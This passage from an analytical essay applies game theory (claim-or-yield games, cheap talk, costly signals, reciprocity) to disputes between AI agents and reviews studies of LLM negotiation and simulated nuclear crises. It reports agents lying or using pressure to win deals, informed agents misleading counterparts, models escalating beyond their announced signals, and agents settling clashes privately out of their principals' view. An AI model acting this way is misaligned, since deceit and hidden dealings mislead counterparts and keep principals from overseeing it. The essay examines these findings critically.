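Some evidence also suggests that long stand-offs are harder to leave. The University of Nottingham (2011) reported an experiment with a version of the claim-or-yield game called chicken. When volunteers played a single round, 37% "crashed" by refusing to give way. In a version that could escalate over four rounds, 79% of those who reached the last round crashed, although the final payoffs were the same. But players who gave way early never reached the last round, so those who remained were probably stubborn to begin with. The gap between 37% and 79% therefore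 overstates the extra rounds' effect on any one player.

Governments sometimes limit audience costs by keeping confrontations secret. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft during the Korean War, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew about them, but the US government kept quiet. Carson argues that leaders on both sides wanted to keep the war limited and feared that publicity would create pressure to widen it. They never signed an agreement to stay silent, but each side could see that the other was doing so.

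Two AI agents could do something similar by settling a clash in a private channel. But this may hide the clash from their principals too. A principal who never hears about a clash cannot object to the settlement or notice that the agent keeps giving way.

### When yielding is too cheap

Reducing the loss of face from yielding can also invite more demands, especially if it is reduced for only one side. Suppose both parties start at *f* = 1 and claim half of the time. A friendly colleague then offers B a graceful way out, which reduces B's loss of face to *f* = 0, and B claims only 40% of the time. A's *f* is still 1. Claiming now brings A 4 − 7 × 0.4 = 1.2, while yielding brings 2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, so A starts to claim every time. Once B notices, its best reply is to yield every time, which ends the fighting but leaves B with nothing. A halfway suggestion from a mediator is safer in this respect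 because it gives both sides the same way out.

A small penalty for backing down also encourages bluffing. Suppose a party makes a demand it has no intention of fighting for, and drops it at the first sign of resistance. It gains 4 if the other side gives way and loses *f* if it has to back down. If the other side gives way with probability *y*, the bluff is worth trying when 4*y* > *f*(1 − *y*), which simplifies to *y* > *f*/(4 + *f*). The other side would have to give way more than a third of the time at *f* = 2, and more than a fifth of the time at *f* = 1. At *f* = 0, any probability above zero is enough. This matters more for software than for people, because an agent can send thousands of speculative demands with very little effort.

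### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent might care about face on behalf of its principal. The review that A could file in the scheduling experiment would damage the standing of B's principal at work. An agent that haggles in public for a company is in a similar position. The loss of face is real in these cases, but the agent has to guess how much its principal minds. A team lead may not care which assistant yielded first. If so, an assistant that holds out to protect her dignity may lose her the meeting. She could prevent this by telling the assistant what she cares about.

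An agent could also lose face through a record that other agents read. Suppose every agent that reads about a surrender expects another one, and so always claims. The agent that surrendered then gets 0 from its next encounter with each reader, instead of the 1.2 it could expect in the basic game. With one reader, yielding loses it an extra 1.2, and if its counterpart faces the same loss, the formula gives fights in 28% of encounters. With two readers, the loss is 2.4 and fights occur in 59% of encounters. With three, the loss is above 3 and both sides always claim. These figures quantify Goffman's practical worry, assuming that every later encounter is a separate basic game. Keeping settlements off the record would reduce the loss, but also make the record less useful to everyone who relies on it.

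An agent has no such reason to protect its face if its principal doesn't care and there is no record that it yielded. It might do so anyway, because language models learn from text by people who care a great deal about face. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that larger models had learned many of the ways people protect one another's feelings. When a model had to be both honest and kind about a terrible performance, it tended to say that the performance "wasn't terrible", as people do. Human judges preferred the models' feedback to human-written feedback in 66% of comparisons.

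The models also relied too much on hedging and distance, even where people would try to build rapport, and sometimes softened criticism when the task was only to inform. Zhao and Hawkins tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now two years old. More importantly, their experiment was about sparing somebody else's face, and a model could be good at that without ever defending its own. A version of Johnson's experiment could directly test whether agents defend their own face, by giving an agent the same threat with and without an observer and counting how often it refuses. If agents refused more often when watched, even with nothing at stake for their principals, changing their training or instructions would make more sense than continuing to offer them graceful exits.

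### Pressure in the scheduling dispute

The table shows what happened in the scheduling experiment by Smith and colleagues when one assistant tried to make the other yield, for every combination of models.

| A's instructions | A's preferred slot | A slot A found acceptable | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% |
| Lie if useful | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
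| Use pressure | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |

The instructions to use pressure were almost the reverse of Schelling's advice. They barred A from giving up its slot, suggesting another one or arguing about the merits, so B could only submit or hold out. Lying failed much less often than pressure, possibly because a false excuse gives B as good a reason to move as a true one, so B can yield without feeling or looking beaten. A simpler explanation is that B believed the lie and thought no better slot was available.

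However, the experiment cannot show that pressure is worse than lying. Smith and colleagues warn against comparing the two because of the ban on conceding and because the pressure runs were shorter. About half of the pressure runs reached the 8-message limit, including every run that ended without a meeting, so the 53.5% figure for A's wins is probably too low.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted most, behaved much like Johnson's defiant students. Sonnet offered a slot that suited both principals in 94% of runs when A tried to persuade it, but in only 27% when A used pressure. A's threats may have made Sonnet less willing to compromise, although Sonnet also had fewer messages in which to make an offer under pressure. A model with no concern for face would act the same way if it had a policy of never rewarding threats.

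The persuasion runs show a different obstacle, which is that a face-saving way to yield is of little use to an agent instructed not to take it. Sonnet nearly always offered a compromise in these runs, but 62% of them still ended without a meeting because A's instructions told it to hold its slot unless something really changed the situation. A would have lost little face by accepting B's offer, since 09:00 also suited A's principal. Across the whole experiment, 2,062 runs ended without a meeting, and in every one A was still holding its first choice at the end.

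In the paper's other tests, B had to approve or reject A's work, and it never gave a threat as its reason for approving. The threats may have had no effect, or B may have yielded to them because A's arguments gave it another reason to give. The scheduling runs partly test this, because A was not allowed to argue its case there and still got its preferred slot more than half the time. Some models evidently yield even without much of another reason to give. But A also refused to compromise, and that alone may have won it some of those slots.

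### Warmth and politeness

If saving face helps AI agents agree, then friendlier agents should reach more deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, reports the largest study of this. Entrants in a competition wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the organisers ran the agents against each other in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. Agents that thanked the other side or asked it questions also reached more deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value.

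That split fits the game, where being ready to claim helps an agent against a party that yields. But the organisers did not assign warmth at random. Someone who tells an agent to be warm may also write better instructions in general, or tell it to be more flexible about price. So the competition can't separate the effect of a friendly tone from that of better offers.

The same problem affects a smaller study that did control the instructions. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 second-hand listings in English and in Korean. The copies reached agreement in 77.3% of the Korean negotiations and 52.5% of the English ones. Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers later made larger concessions, which accounted for the difference. These sellers also softened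 their rejections and counter-offers more often (11.7%, against 3.6% in English).

Eom and Khandwekar do not claim that the politeness caused the extra deals. They had also translated the agents' instructions, and "headstrong" may sound milder in Korean. With a second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap was smaller, at 13.9 points, and its margin of error extended to zero. Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.51 in English on a scale from 0 (the buyer's target) to 1 (the seller's). The two averages cover different sets of deals, but they suggest that sellers who yielded more easily also got less for their goods.

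To isolate the effect of wording, Li and colleagues changed the tone of messages while keeping their content fixed. They used Werewolf, a party game in which the majority tries to identify hidden enemies through discussion and votes. Seven copies of a DeepSeek model played each game. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day, rewrote what one player said, and replayed the day to see how the others reacted. They made the speaker blunt to everyone, friendly to everyone, friendly only to players it trusted, or friendly only to players it distrusted. They left out hints because these lost too much of the meaning, and negative politeness because it would have made the speaker sound less certain.

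The changes in tone had almost no effect. After each day, the players rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10. These ratings moved by 0.62 points on average even when the researchers replayed a day without rewriting anything, and changing the speaker's tone never added more than 0.01 to that. Tone had no detectable effect on votes either. The agents' own wording was blunt in 88% of the remarks that could threaten someone's face, whereas Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedged when asked for feedback.

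This is the best evidence so far that polite wording alone has little effect between language models, although it comes from one model and one game. It also leaves the main question about face open, because Werewolf players decide whom to trust and rarely have to give up something they have claimed while the others watch. To test that, researchers would need to keep an offer fixed, vary how much face an agent loses by accepting it, and count how many agents accept.

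## Statements of intent that cannot be checked

In the Werewolf games, changing the tone of a message made almost no difference, but its content may matter more. An agent can announce that it will hold out, give way or leave a rival alone. Game theorists call such an announcement *cheap talk* if it binds nobody, the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Cheap talk achieved nothing in Fearon's model of war, but it can help a great deal in other settings. Its usefulness depends largely on whether the speaker would also want to be believed if the statement were false.

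### How much a biased speaker can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked this out for private facts in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose an assistant tells a booking system how long a meeting its principal needs, and any length from 0 to 100 minutes is equally likely. The system wants to book exactly the time needed, but the assistant wants 10 minutes more. If the system believed exact figures, the assistant would add 10 minutes to each one, so the system can't rely on them.

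The assistant can still honestly report "under 30 minutes" or "over 30 minutes". The system then books the middle of that range, 15 or 65 minutes. An assistant whose principal needs exactly 30 minutes would like 40, which is 25 minutes from both bookings, so it has no preference between them. The assistant prefers the short booking if the principal needs less than 30 minutes and the long one if the principal needs more, so it has no reason to lie.

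With a bias of 5 minutes instead of 10, the assistant could credibly distinguish three ranges, but with a bias of 25 minutes or more it could convey nothing. So vague statements can be believable when precise ones are not, and the two sides can share more detail when their interests are closer.

### Announcing "claim"

Statements about intentions run into trouble in the claim-or-yield game. Suppose that before choosing, each side announces "claim" or "yield" at the same moment. If the announcements differ, both sides follow them. If they match, both fall back on the symmetric equilibrium, which is worth 1.2 to each. A's payoffs are then:

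| | B announces "claim" | B announces "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces "claim"** | 1.2 | 4 |
| **A announces "yield"** | 0 | 1.2 |

A and B each do better by announcing "claim", whatever the other announces. Both therefore always announce "claim", learn nothing from the announcements, and fight in 16% of encounters, as they would without them. They would still announce "claim" if fights did more damage. They would actually claim less often, but the equilibrium would still be worth more to each party than the 0 it gets by yielding to a claim.

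Joseph Farrell showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) that announcements can help when the side that gives way still gains something. One example is the office dispute without the 09:00 slot, if each side values its own slot at 2, the other's slot at 1 and no meeting at 0. If the two assistants pick slots without talking, each holds out for its own slot two-thirds of the time, and they get a meeting in 44% of cases. If they can first make announcements under the same rules as before, each announces that it will hold out 80% of the time, and they get a meeting in 62% of cases. An assistant is sometimes willing to announce that it will give way because the other side's slot is worth 1 to it, while picking without an agreement is worth only 0.67 on average.

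In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Matthew Rabin later suggested testing whether the speaker would want such a statement to be believed only if it were true. "I will claim" fails this test because A wants B to believe it and yield, whatever A plans to do. If A plans to claim, it gets 4 instead of −3 when B yields. If A secretly plans to yield, it gets 2 instead of 0.

Talk can prevent fights in the claim-or-yield game if the parties use it to draw lots. They can agree that A claims if their words match and B claims if they differ, and then each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot change the odds. Each side gets 4 half of the time, an average of 2, and neither gains by ignoring the result, because yielding is the best reply to a claim. But both must already accept the rule, and they must speak simultaneously, because whoever speaks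 second can choose the winner. Agents that take turns sending messages don't meet the second condition.

### Talk between language models

Language models can be more peaceful when they can talk to each other, though not necessarily because they believe each other's messages. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful partner, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Of 80 games without a message channel, 65% ended in war. When each agent could post non-binding public messages, 42.5% did.

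A promise not to attack should be worthless here by Farrell and Rabin's test, because even an agent that plans to attack wants its partner to hold back. The timing of the wars also suggests that the messages did not reassure anyone. Nearly all the wars began in the first period (51 of 52 without the channel and 33 of 34 with it), but agents saw each other's messages only from the second period onwards. Almost the whole drop therefore came before any agent had read its partner's messages. Perhaps agents held back because they expected to be able to talk later, or because writing a peaceful message made a peaceful action seem natural. The channel mostly prevented mutual attacks, which fell from 27 to 7, while attacks on a peaceful partner went from 25 to 27.

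Messages help more in a task where both sides lose if they fail to coordinate. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) presents a game in which two agents buy materials from a shared stock for private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. If their combined orders for any material exceed the stock, both get nothing for that round. They play four rounds and can send up to five messages each before ordering. In the most competitive version, the agents can jointly earn only half of what they could earn in total if each had the stock to itself. Agents in this version earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward when they could talk and 18.0% when they could not. As in Farrell's case, an agent that takes less can still earn something.

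Agents that could talk still left more than a third of the reward unclaimed, even though each model could find the best allocation when it worked alone with full information. Yao and colleagues trace the gap to failures of *grounding*, the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other well enough. Agents lost track of what they had agreed, stuck to early proposals, settled for equal splits when unequal ones would have earned more in total, and did worse without a shared history. Neither poor reasoning nor missing information was enough to explain the gap. Two honest agents that could check all of each other's facts might therefore still come into conflict because they understood the plan differently.

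The agents often recovered after ordering too much, scoring points in the next round 83.3% of the time. But a shared history could also lead them to repeat poor orders. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash played itself with fully compatible goals and fell short of the best result, it repeated its previous order in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one side's memory was wiped between rounds.

### Lies that do not pay yet

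In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied what agents say about private facts. A buyer and a seller haggled over a cheap product for up to six rounds. The most the buyer would pay was always higher than the least the seller would accept, so a deal was always possible. In some runs, only one side knew both limits. One seller who would accept as little as $1.29 offered rice at $1.95 and called it a fair price.

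The better-informed agents regularly misled their counterparts, who were mildly inclined to believe them. Yet in all five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the side that knew less got the better deal. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, buyers running on the two Claude models took about 70% of the gains from trade. The uninformed side opened with an ambitious price, and the informed side conceded towards it. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the lies caused few breakdowns.

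It would be risky to rely on agents being honest. When researchers trained agents to maximise profit, the agents won better deals and became less honest. Training the buyer and seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and reduced the total gain. A company that tunes its agent for profit may therefore get one that lies, even if the company didn't intend this. Lying was already advantageous in the scheduling dispute. However, the honesty ratings came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the bargaining models.

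Taking words away can change who benefits from a negotiation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand there would be. When they restricted agents to numerical offers, buyers running on GPT-5 mini increased their share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's stronger models, the sellers gained instead. The words had affected how the gains were split, though perhaps by persuading rather than by conveying facts.

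### Reassurance that costs something

An action can be more convincing than a statement if it would harm a dishonest party more than an honest one. Mobilising troops shows resolve in this way, and a concession can show peaceful intentions. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd asks how a party that only wants to be safe can distinguish itself from an aggressor that also claims to be peaceful. His answer is to make a concession small enough for the peaceful party to risk but large enough that an aggressor would not make it just to gain trust.

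Suppose the Rust agent in the migration dispute offers to give up its administrator rights, hoping that the Go agent will then shut down its defensive script. If the Rust agent is peaceful, it values the end of hostilities at 3 and the rights, which give it some protection, at 1, so it gains 2 by conceding. If it is planning an attack, it values a defenceless rival at 4 but the rights at 5, because losing them would spoil much of the plan. An aggressor would lose 1 overall and so would not make the offer, which means the Go agent can trust a counterpart that gives up its rights.

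The Go agent has to see that the rights are gone and know roughly what they would be worth to an aggressor, but it doesn't have to see the other agent's code or intentions. If the Rust agent has secretly kept a second account with the same rights, it gives up almost nothing and the concession proves nothing. This is a bigger problem for software than for armies, because an agent can copy a password or a program instantly. Kydd applies his argument to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. He could not copy the divisions he withdrew, and Western governments could watch them leave.

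The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more gradual approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps, specifying what it will do and when. It carries them out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other side to reciprocate in whatever way it chooses. It keeps enough strength to retaliate throughout, and answers any attack in proportion. If the other side reciprocates, the steps get bigger.

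In the migration dispute, an agent might announce that it will stop its script for ten minutes at 14:00. The other agents would need to receive that message beforehand and then see whether the script stopped. The message is cheap talk, but the others would know from it what to look for, so they are less likely to take the pause for a crash or a trick. An aggressor could also pause for ten minutes without losing much, so the first few steps are weak evidence of intentions. They become convincing as they add up, or once they are large enough to pass Kydd's test.

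In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this as a real-life trial of Osgood's idea, although both governments already had reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis.

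### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared what language models announce with what they then do. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, publicly signalled what it meant to do, and privately chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only their descriptions.

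Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall (75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini). When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals in 84% of cases. At the middle level, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, as did 60% at the highest level. In one case it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy major cities. Payne sees this as a strategy of earning trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high.

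The scoring exaggerates the contrast. Payne counted a signal as a match if the action came within 50 points of it, and all non-nuclear forms of escalation lie between 3 and 100. By this measure, a leader who announced limited sanctions (20) and then ordered artillery and air strikes (60) would have kept its word. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step further than announced counts as a broken promise. Payne also appears to have grouped the turns by the action taken rather than by the signal, which puts more unannounced escalations in the higher groups. Claude may well have been less reliable at high stakes, but 84% and 40% are not comparable measures of honesty.

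Each side saw its rival's signal only after the turn was over, when it could also see the rival's action. A signal therefore came too late to warn or reassure the other side about that turn, and could only influence how it judged later moves.

Threats about later turns could still have made rivals step down. Payne counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival stepped down on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to follow through, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently, yet their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%. Payne concludes that threats provoked rivals more often than they subdued them, but he doesn't report how often rivals stepped down without being threatened, which he would need to support that conclusion.

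### Did credibility make things worse?

Payne claims that a war can speed up when each side trusts the other's word. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible. He reports that this game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. One Claude chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, reasoning that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked.

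The turn-4 figure is doubtful. Payne's table gives turn 6 for the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, but neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The column therefore probably records the first nuclear *signal*, at least for that pair. The Claude game still escalated very fast, since the decision to launch the strikes came on turn 5.

The other two games of this kind don't support the explanation. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The two copies of Gemini had little trust in each other and, by Payne's table, went nuclear on turn 1. The three games also used different scenarios. What a party is credible about seems to matter more than how credible it is, because a believable promise of restraint calls for a different reply than a believable threat to attack. Payne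 similarly argues that GPT-5.2's reliable restraint in games without a deadline encouraged rivals to attack it.

### Why nobody conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne suggests that training may make models more able to escalate than to give in, or that models may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

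The game's rules are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was. A lead of five points won the game, and the two sides had no way to settle. A leader who withdrew while its rival only protested would therefore lose territory. In Fearon's model, both sides can do better by agreeing than by fighting, but here one side's gain was always the other's loss. Some scenarios also included a warning that allies would desert a leader who backed down, so the game's design penalized losing face. Kydd's and Osgood's methods work only if the other side can gain from responding peacefully, and in this game it could gain very little.

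A model that refused to concede under these rules was mostly following them. To test whether models can make peace, researchers would need to add a settlement that both sides prefer to continued fighting, and let each side see the other's announcement before acting.

### Deadlines and accidents

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it ordered multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19, after what Payne describes as 18 turns of restraint. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but its signal on that turn announced exactly the strikes it chose. Gemini did not anticipate the strikes because it had relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior and could not read the announcement in time.

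The deadline may not have caused all of this change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the leader was told that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that defeat would mean the end of the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario.

Accidents made signals harder to interpret. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one to three steps more severe an action, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Models could have told their rivals that an escalation was accidental, and their instructions prompted them to consider it, but none did. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, much as the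 agents in the migration dispute assumed that any interference was hostile.

Admitting to an accident might not have helped, because a deliberate attacker would offer the same excuse. The claim would be more believable if the model also pulled back further than its original position, but under these rules it would lose territory by doing so.

The accidents also distort the results. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make an action more severe, and that Payne included the accidental escalations in each model's totals. It also points out that those two accidents ended their games at once, so GPT-5.2 never had a chance to explain or retreat.

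### Would it happen again?

Payne ran each combination of models and scenario only once, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered consistently when asked each question about nuclear crisis scenarios five times with the answers in a different order. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions on escalation. A single game involves dozens of such choices, each of which affects the next, so one game per condition is weak evidence of what a model usually does.

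The models in that test chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of their answers, depending on the model. These percentages measure something different from Payne's 95%, which is the share of games in which either side used a tactical nuclear weapon on any turn. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to separate questions, with no rival responding.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that build on Payne's but use more concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay ran hundreds of repetitions, gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. He gives no figures, and the instruction to consider restraint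 may have produced some of the restraint he saw. Still, his results suggest that the relentless escalation in Payne's games depends partly on their setup.

Part of it may also come from the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on their public statements would learn the exaggerated willingness but not the doubts.

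Payne's three models all date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of his games with newer models. The tests of bargaining and shared understanding also used models that newer ones have replaced. The calculation for the claim-or-yield game doesn't depend on the model, because a more capable agent has just as much reason to announce "claim".

Detecting lies would not be enough to prevent escalation either. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a simulated dispute over Greenland in which eight models chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time, rising to 28.6% when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score in the collection while telling few detectable lies. A monitor that looked only for false statements would have missed this escalation, because an agent can escalate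 without lying if it carries out every threat it makes.

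## Repeated dealing with the same counterpart

A promise to share is easier to believe when whoever makes it would lose later deals by breaking it. Suppose the two team leads from the office dispute meet every week, so their assistants have to agree on a slot each time. Each assistant remembers what the other did last time and can respond accordingly. This is called *direct reciprocity*, and it needs no outside enforcer because the victim of a grab can punish the other assistant by being less accommodating afterwards.

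### How likely the next deal has to be

In the claim-or-yield game, a party that claims while the other yields gets 4 instead of the 2 from sharing. If the other party then stops sharing and the two return to the symmetric equilibrium, each gets 1.2 a round, so the party that claimed gets 0.8 less in every later round than it would have from sharing.

Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Sharing throughout is worth 2/(1 − *w*) on average, and grabbing now is worth 4 + 1.2*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by 1 − *w* shows that sharing is at least as good when

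2 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + 1.2*w*, or *w* ≥ 2/2.8 ≈ 71%.

When the chance of another round is 71%, the parties can expect 2.5 more rounds, and losing 0.8 in each cancels the gain of 2 from grabbing. Above 71%, neither party has a reason to grab. While they share, they never fight, compared with fights in 16% of encounters in the one-off game.

The threat is believable because, once both parties are back in the symmetric equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. A harsher punishment would make the offender yield to the victim's claim in every later round, which leaves the offender with 0 and lowers the threshold to 50%. That is also an equilibrium, but it requires both parties to agree on who the offender was.

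Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it in *CoopEval*. If everyone prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game played once, they can sustain that outcome by threatening to return to the equilibrium, provided another round is likely enough. The theorem doesn't show that they will, because two parties that never start sharing, and get 1.2 a round forever, are also in equilibrium.

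### After a mistake

Never forgiving a grab works badly if the parties sometimes misread each other. With a 5% chance per round that one of them mistakes a peaceful act for a grab, the peace lasts 20 rounds on average (1/0.05). Suppose the chance of another round is 99%, so the relationship lasts 100 rounds on average. Each party then collects roughly 133 in total, compared with 200 if they always shared and 120 if they never did, so refusing to forgive loses most of the gain from sharing.

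Most research on gentler rules uses the *prisoner's dilemma*. It has the same structure as the claim-or-yield game, except that yielding to a claim is even worse than a fight. Yielding is called cooperating, and claiming is called defecting. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, compare several rules that start peacefully and then respond to the previous round:

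- *Tit-for-tat* copies the counterpart's last move.
- *Generous tit-for-tat* does the same but lets some grabs pass, here one in three.
- *Contrite tit-for-tat* keeps track of who is in the wrong. A party that grabs without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by yielding. The victim may grab once in return without losing its own standing.

The table shows what happens when A and B follow the same rule and one thing goes wrong in round 1.

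| Rule and error | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, A grabs by mistake | B grabs | A grabs | B grabs |
| Generous, A grabs by mistake | B grabs (67% chance) | A grabs (44%) | B grabs (30%) |
| Contrite, A grabs by mistake | B grabs, A accepts it | Both share | Both share |
| Contrite, B wrongly thinks A grabbed | B grabs | A grabs | B grabs |

Under tit-for-tat, the feud continues until there is another misreading. In the claim-or-yield game the feud does no harm at first, because each party alternates between 4 and 0 and so averages 2. But if one party misreads the other's yielding as a claim, both claim in the next round, and from then on each copies the other's claim and both get −3 every round. With one misreading every 20 rounds, this happens after about 40 rounds.

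Plain tit-for-tat is also too weak to deter a deliberate grab in this game. A grab gains 2, the retaliation takes back the same amount, and the relationship may end before the retaliation happens. In the prisoner's dilemma that Boerlijst and colleagues use, a grab also gains 2, but the retaliation takes away 3.

Generosity shortens the feud to two further grabs on average, but it lets a deliberate offender go unpunished one time in three. According to Boyd and Mathew (2021), generosity can restore cooperation only when errors are rare. In a generous population, parties that never retaliate do just as well and can spread, and anyone who always grabs can easily exploit them.

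Contrition repairs A's mistake in two rounds, but only because A knows it made one. In the last row of the table, A has done nothing wrong and sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Neither has anything to be contrite about, so they feud as they would under tit-for-tat. The turf war between coding agents began in much this way. In Payne's nuclear simulations, by contrast, the side that had an accident knew about it, so it could have accepted a reprisal without retaliating.

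Boyd and Mathew propose asking a third party what happened. Both sides accept the verdict, and whoever it finds at fault yields once. In their model, an arbitrator that is right 90% of the time is enough to deter deliberate defection, even if half of all attempts to cooperate misfire without the offender noticing. Tossing a coin would not deter it, because the verdict has to depend on what really happened. This is a limited form of explicit verification, since somebody has to check the disputed act but nobody has to read the other side's calendar or code. For coding agents on a shared server, the system log might be enough to settle disputes.

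### What an apology has to cost

An offender could also offer the victim a payment to go straight back to sharing. Suppose the chance of another round is 90%, so the parties can expect nine more. If the payment is 1, an offender can grab and pay every round and keep 3 each time, which is more than sharing gives. The payment therefore has to be more than 2. It also has to be less than the value of returning to sharing, 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, or a party that grabbed by accident would rather let the relationship deteriorate than pay.

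The range between these limits widens as the relationship gets longer and disappears at the 71% threshold. Accepting a single reprisal lowers an offender's payoff by at most 2, so in this game a contrite offender should yield for two rounds instead of one.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) found a similar range in simulations. Its 100 simulated players made agreements, sometimes broke them by mistake, and tended to imitate whoever was doing best. Apologies worked best when they reduced a player's payoff by more than cooperating would have, but by less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. When the reduction was smaller, players who always defected and always apologised took over.

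Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) explain in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* that when an apology requires a sacrifice, the same sacrifice burdens a fake apologiser more than a sincere one. A sincere party makes it once and gets a long peace, whereas a fake one must make it again after every offence. Rosenstock and O'Connor add that an apology need not involve much sacrifice if it is hard to fake, as visible guilt partly is in people. Written apologies between language models lack this safeguard.

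In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate after apologising. They told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each send an apology of up to 30 words, and asked for the next move. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised. GPT-5.5 then cooperated in 96% of cases and Gemini in 99%. The victims cooperated less often, in 66% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Gemini. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when it was the victim. In all 30 such trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected.

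In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of its victim's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent had defected against a cooperative partner.

| Model | Offenders that paid | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
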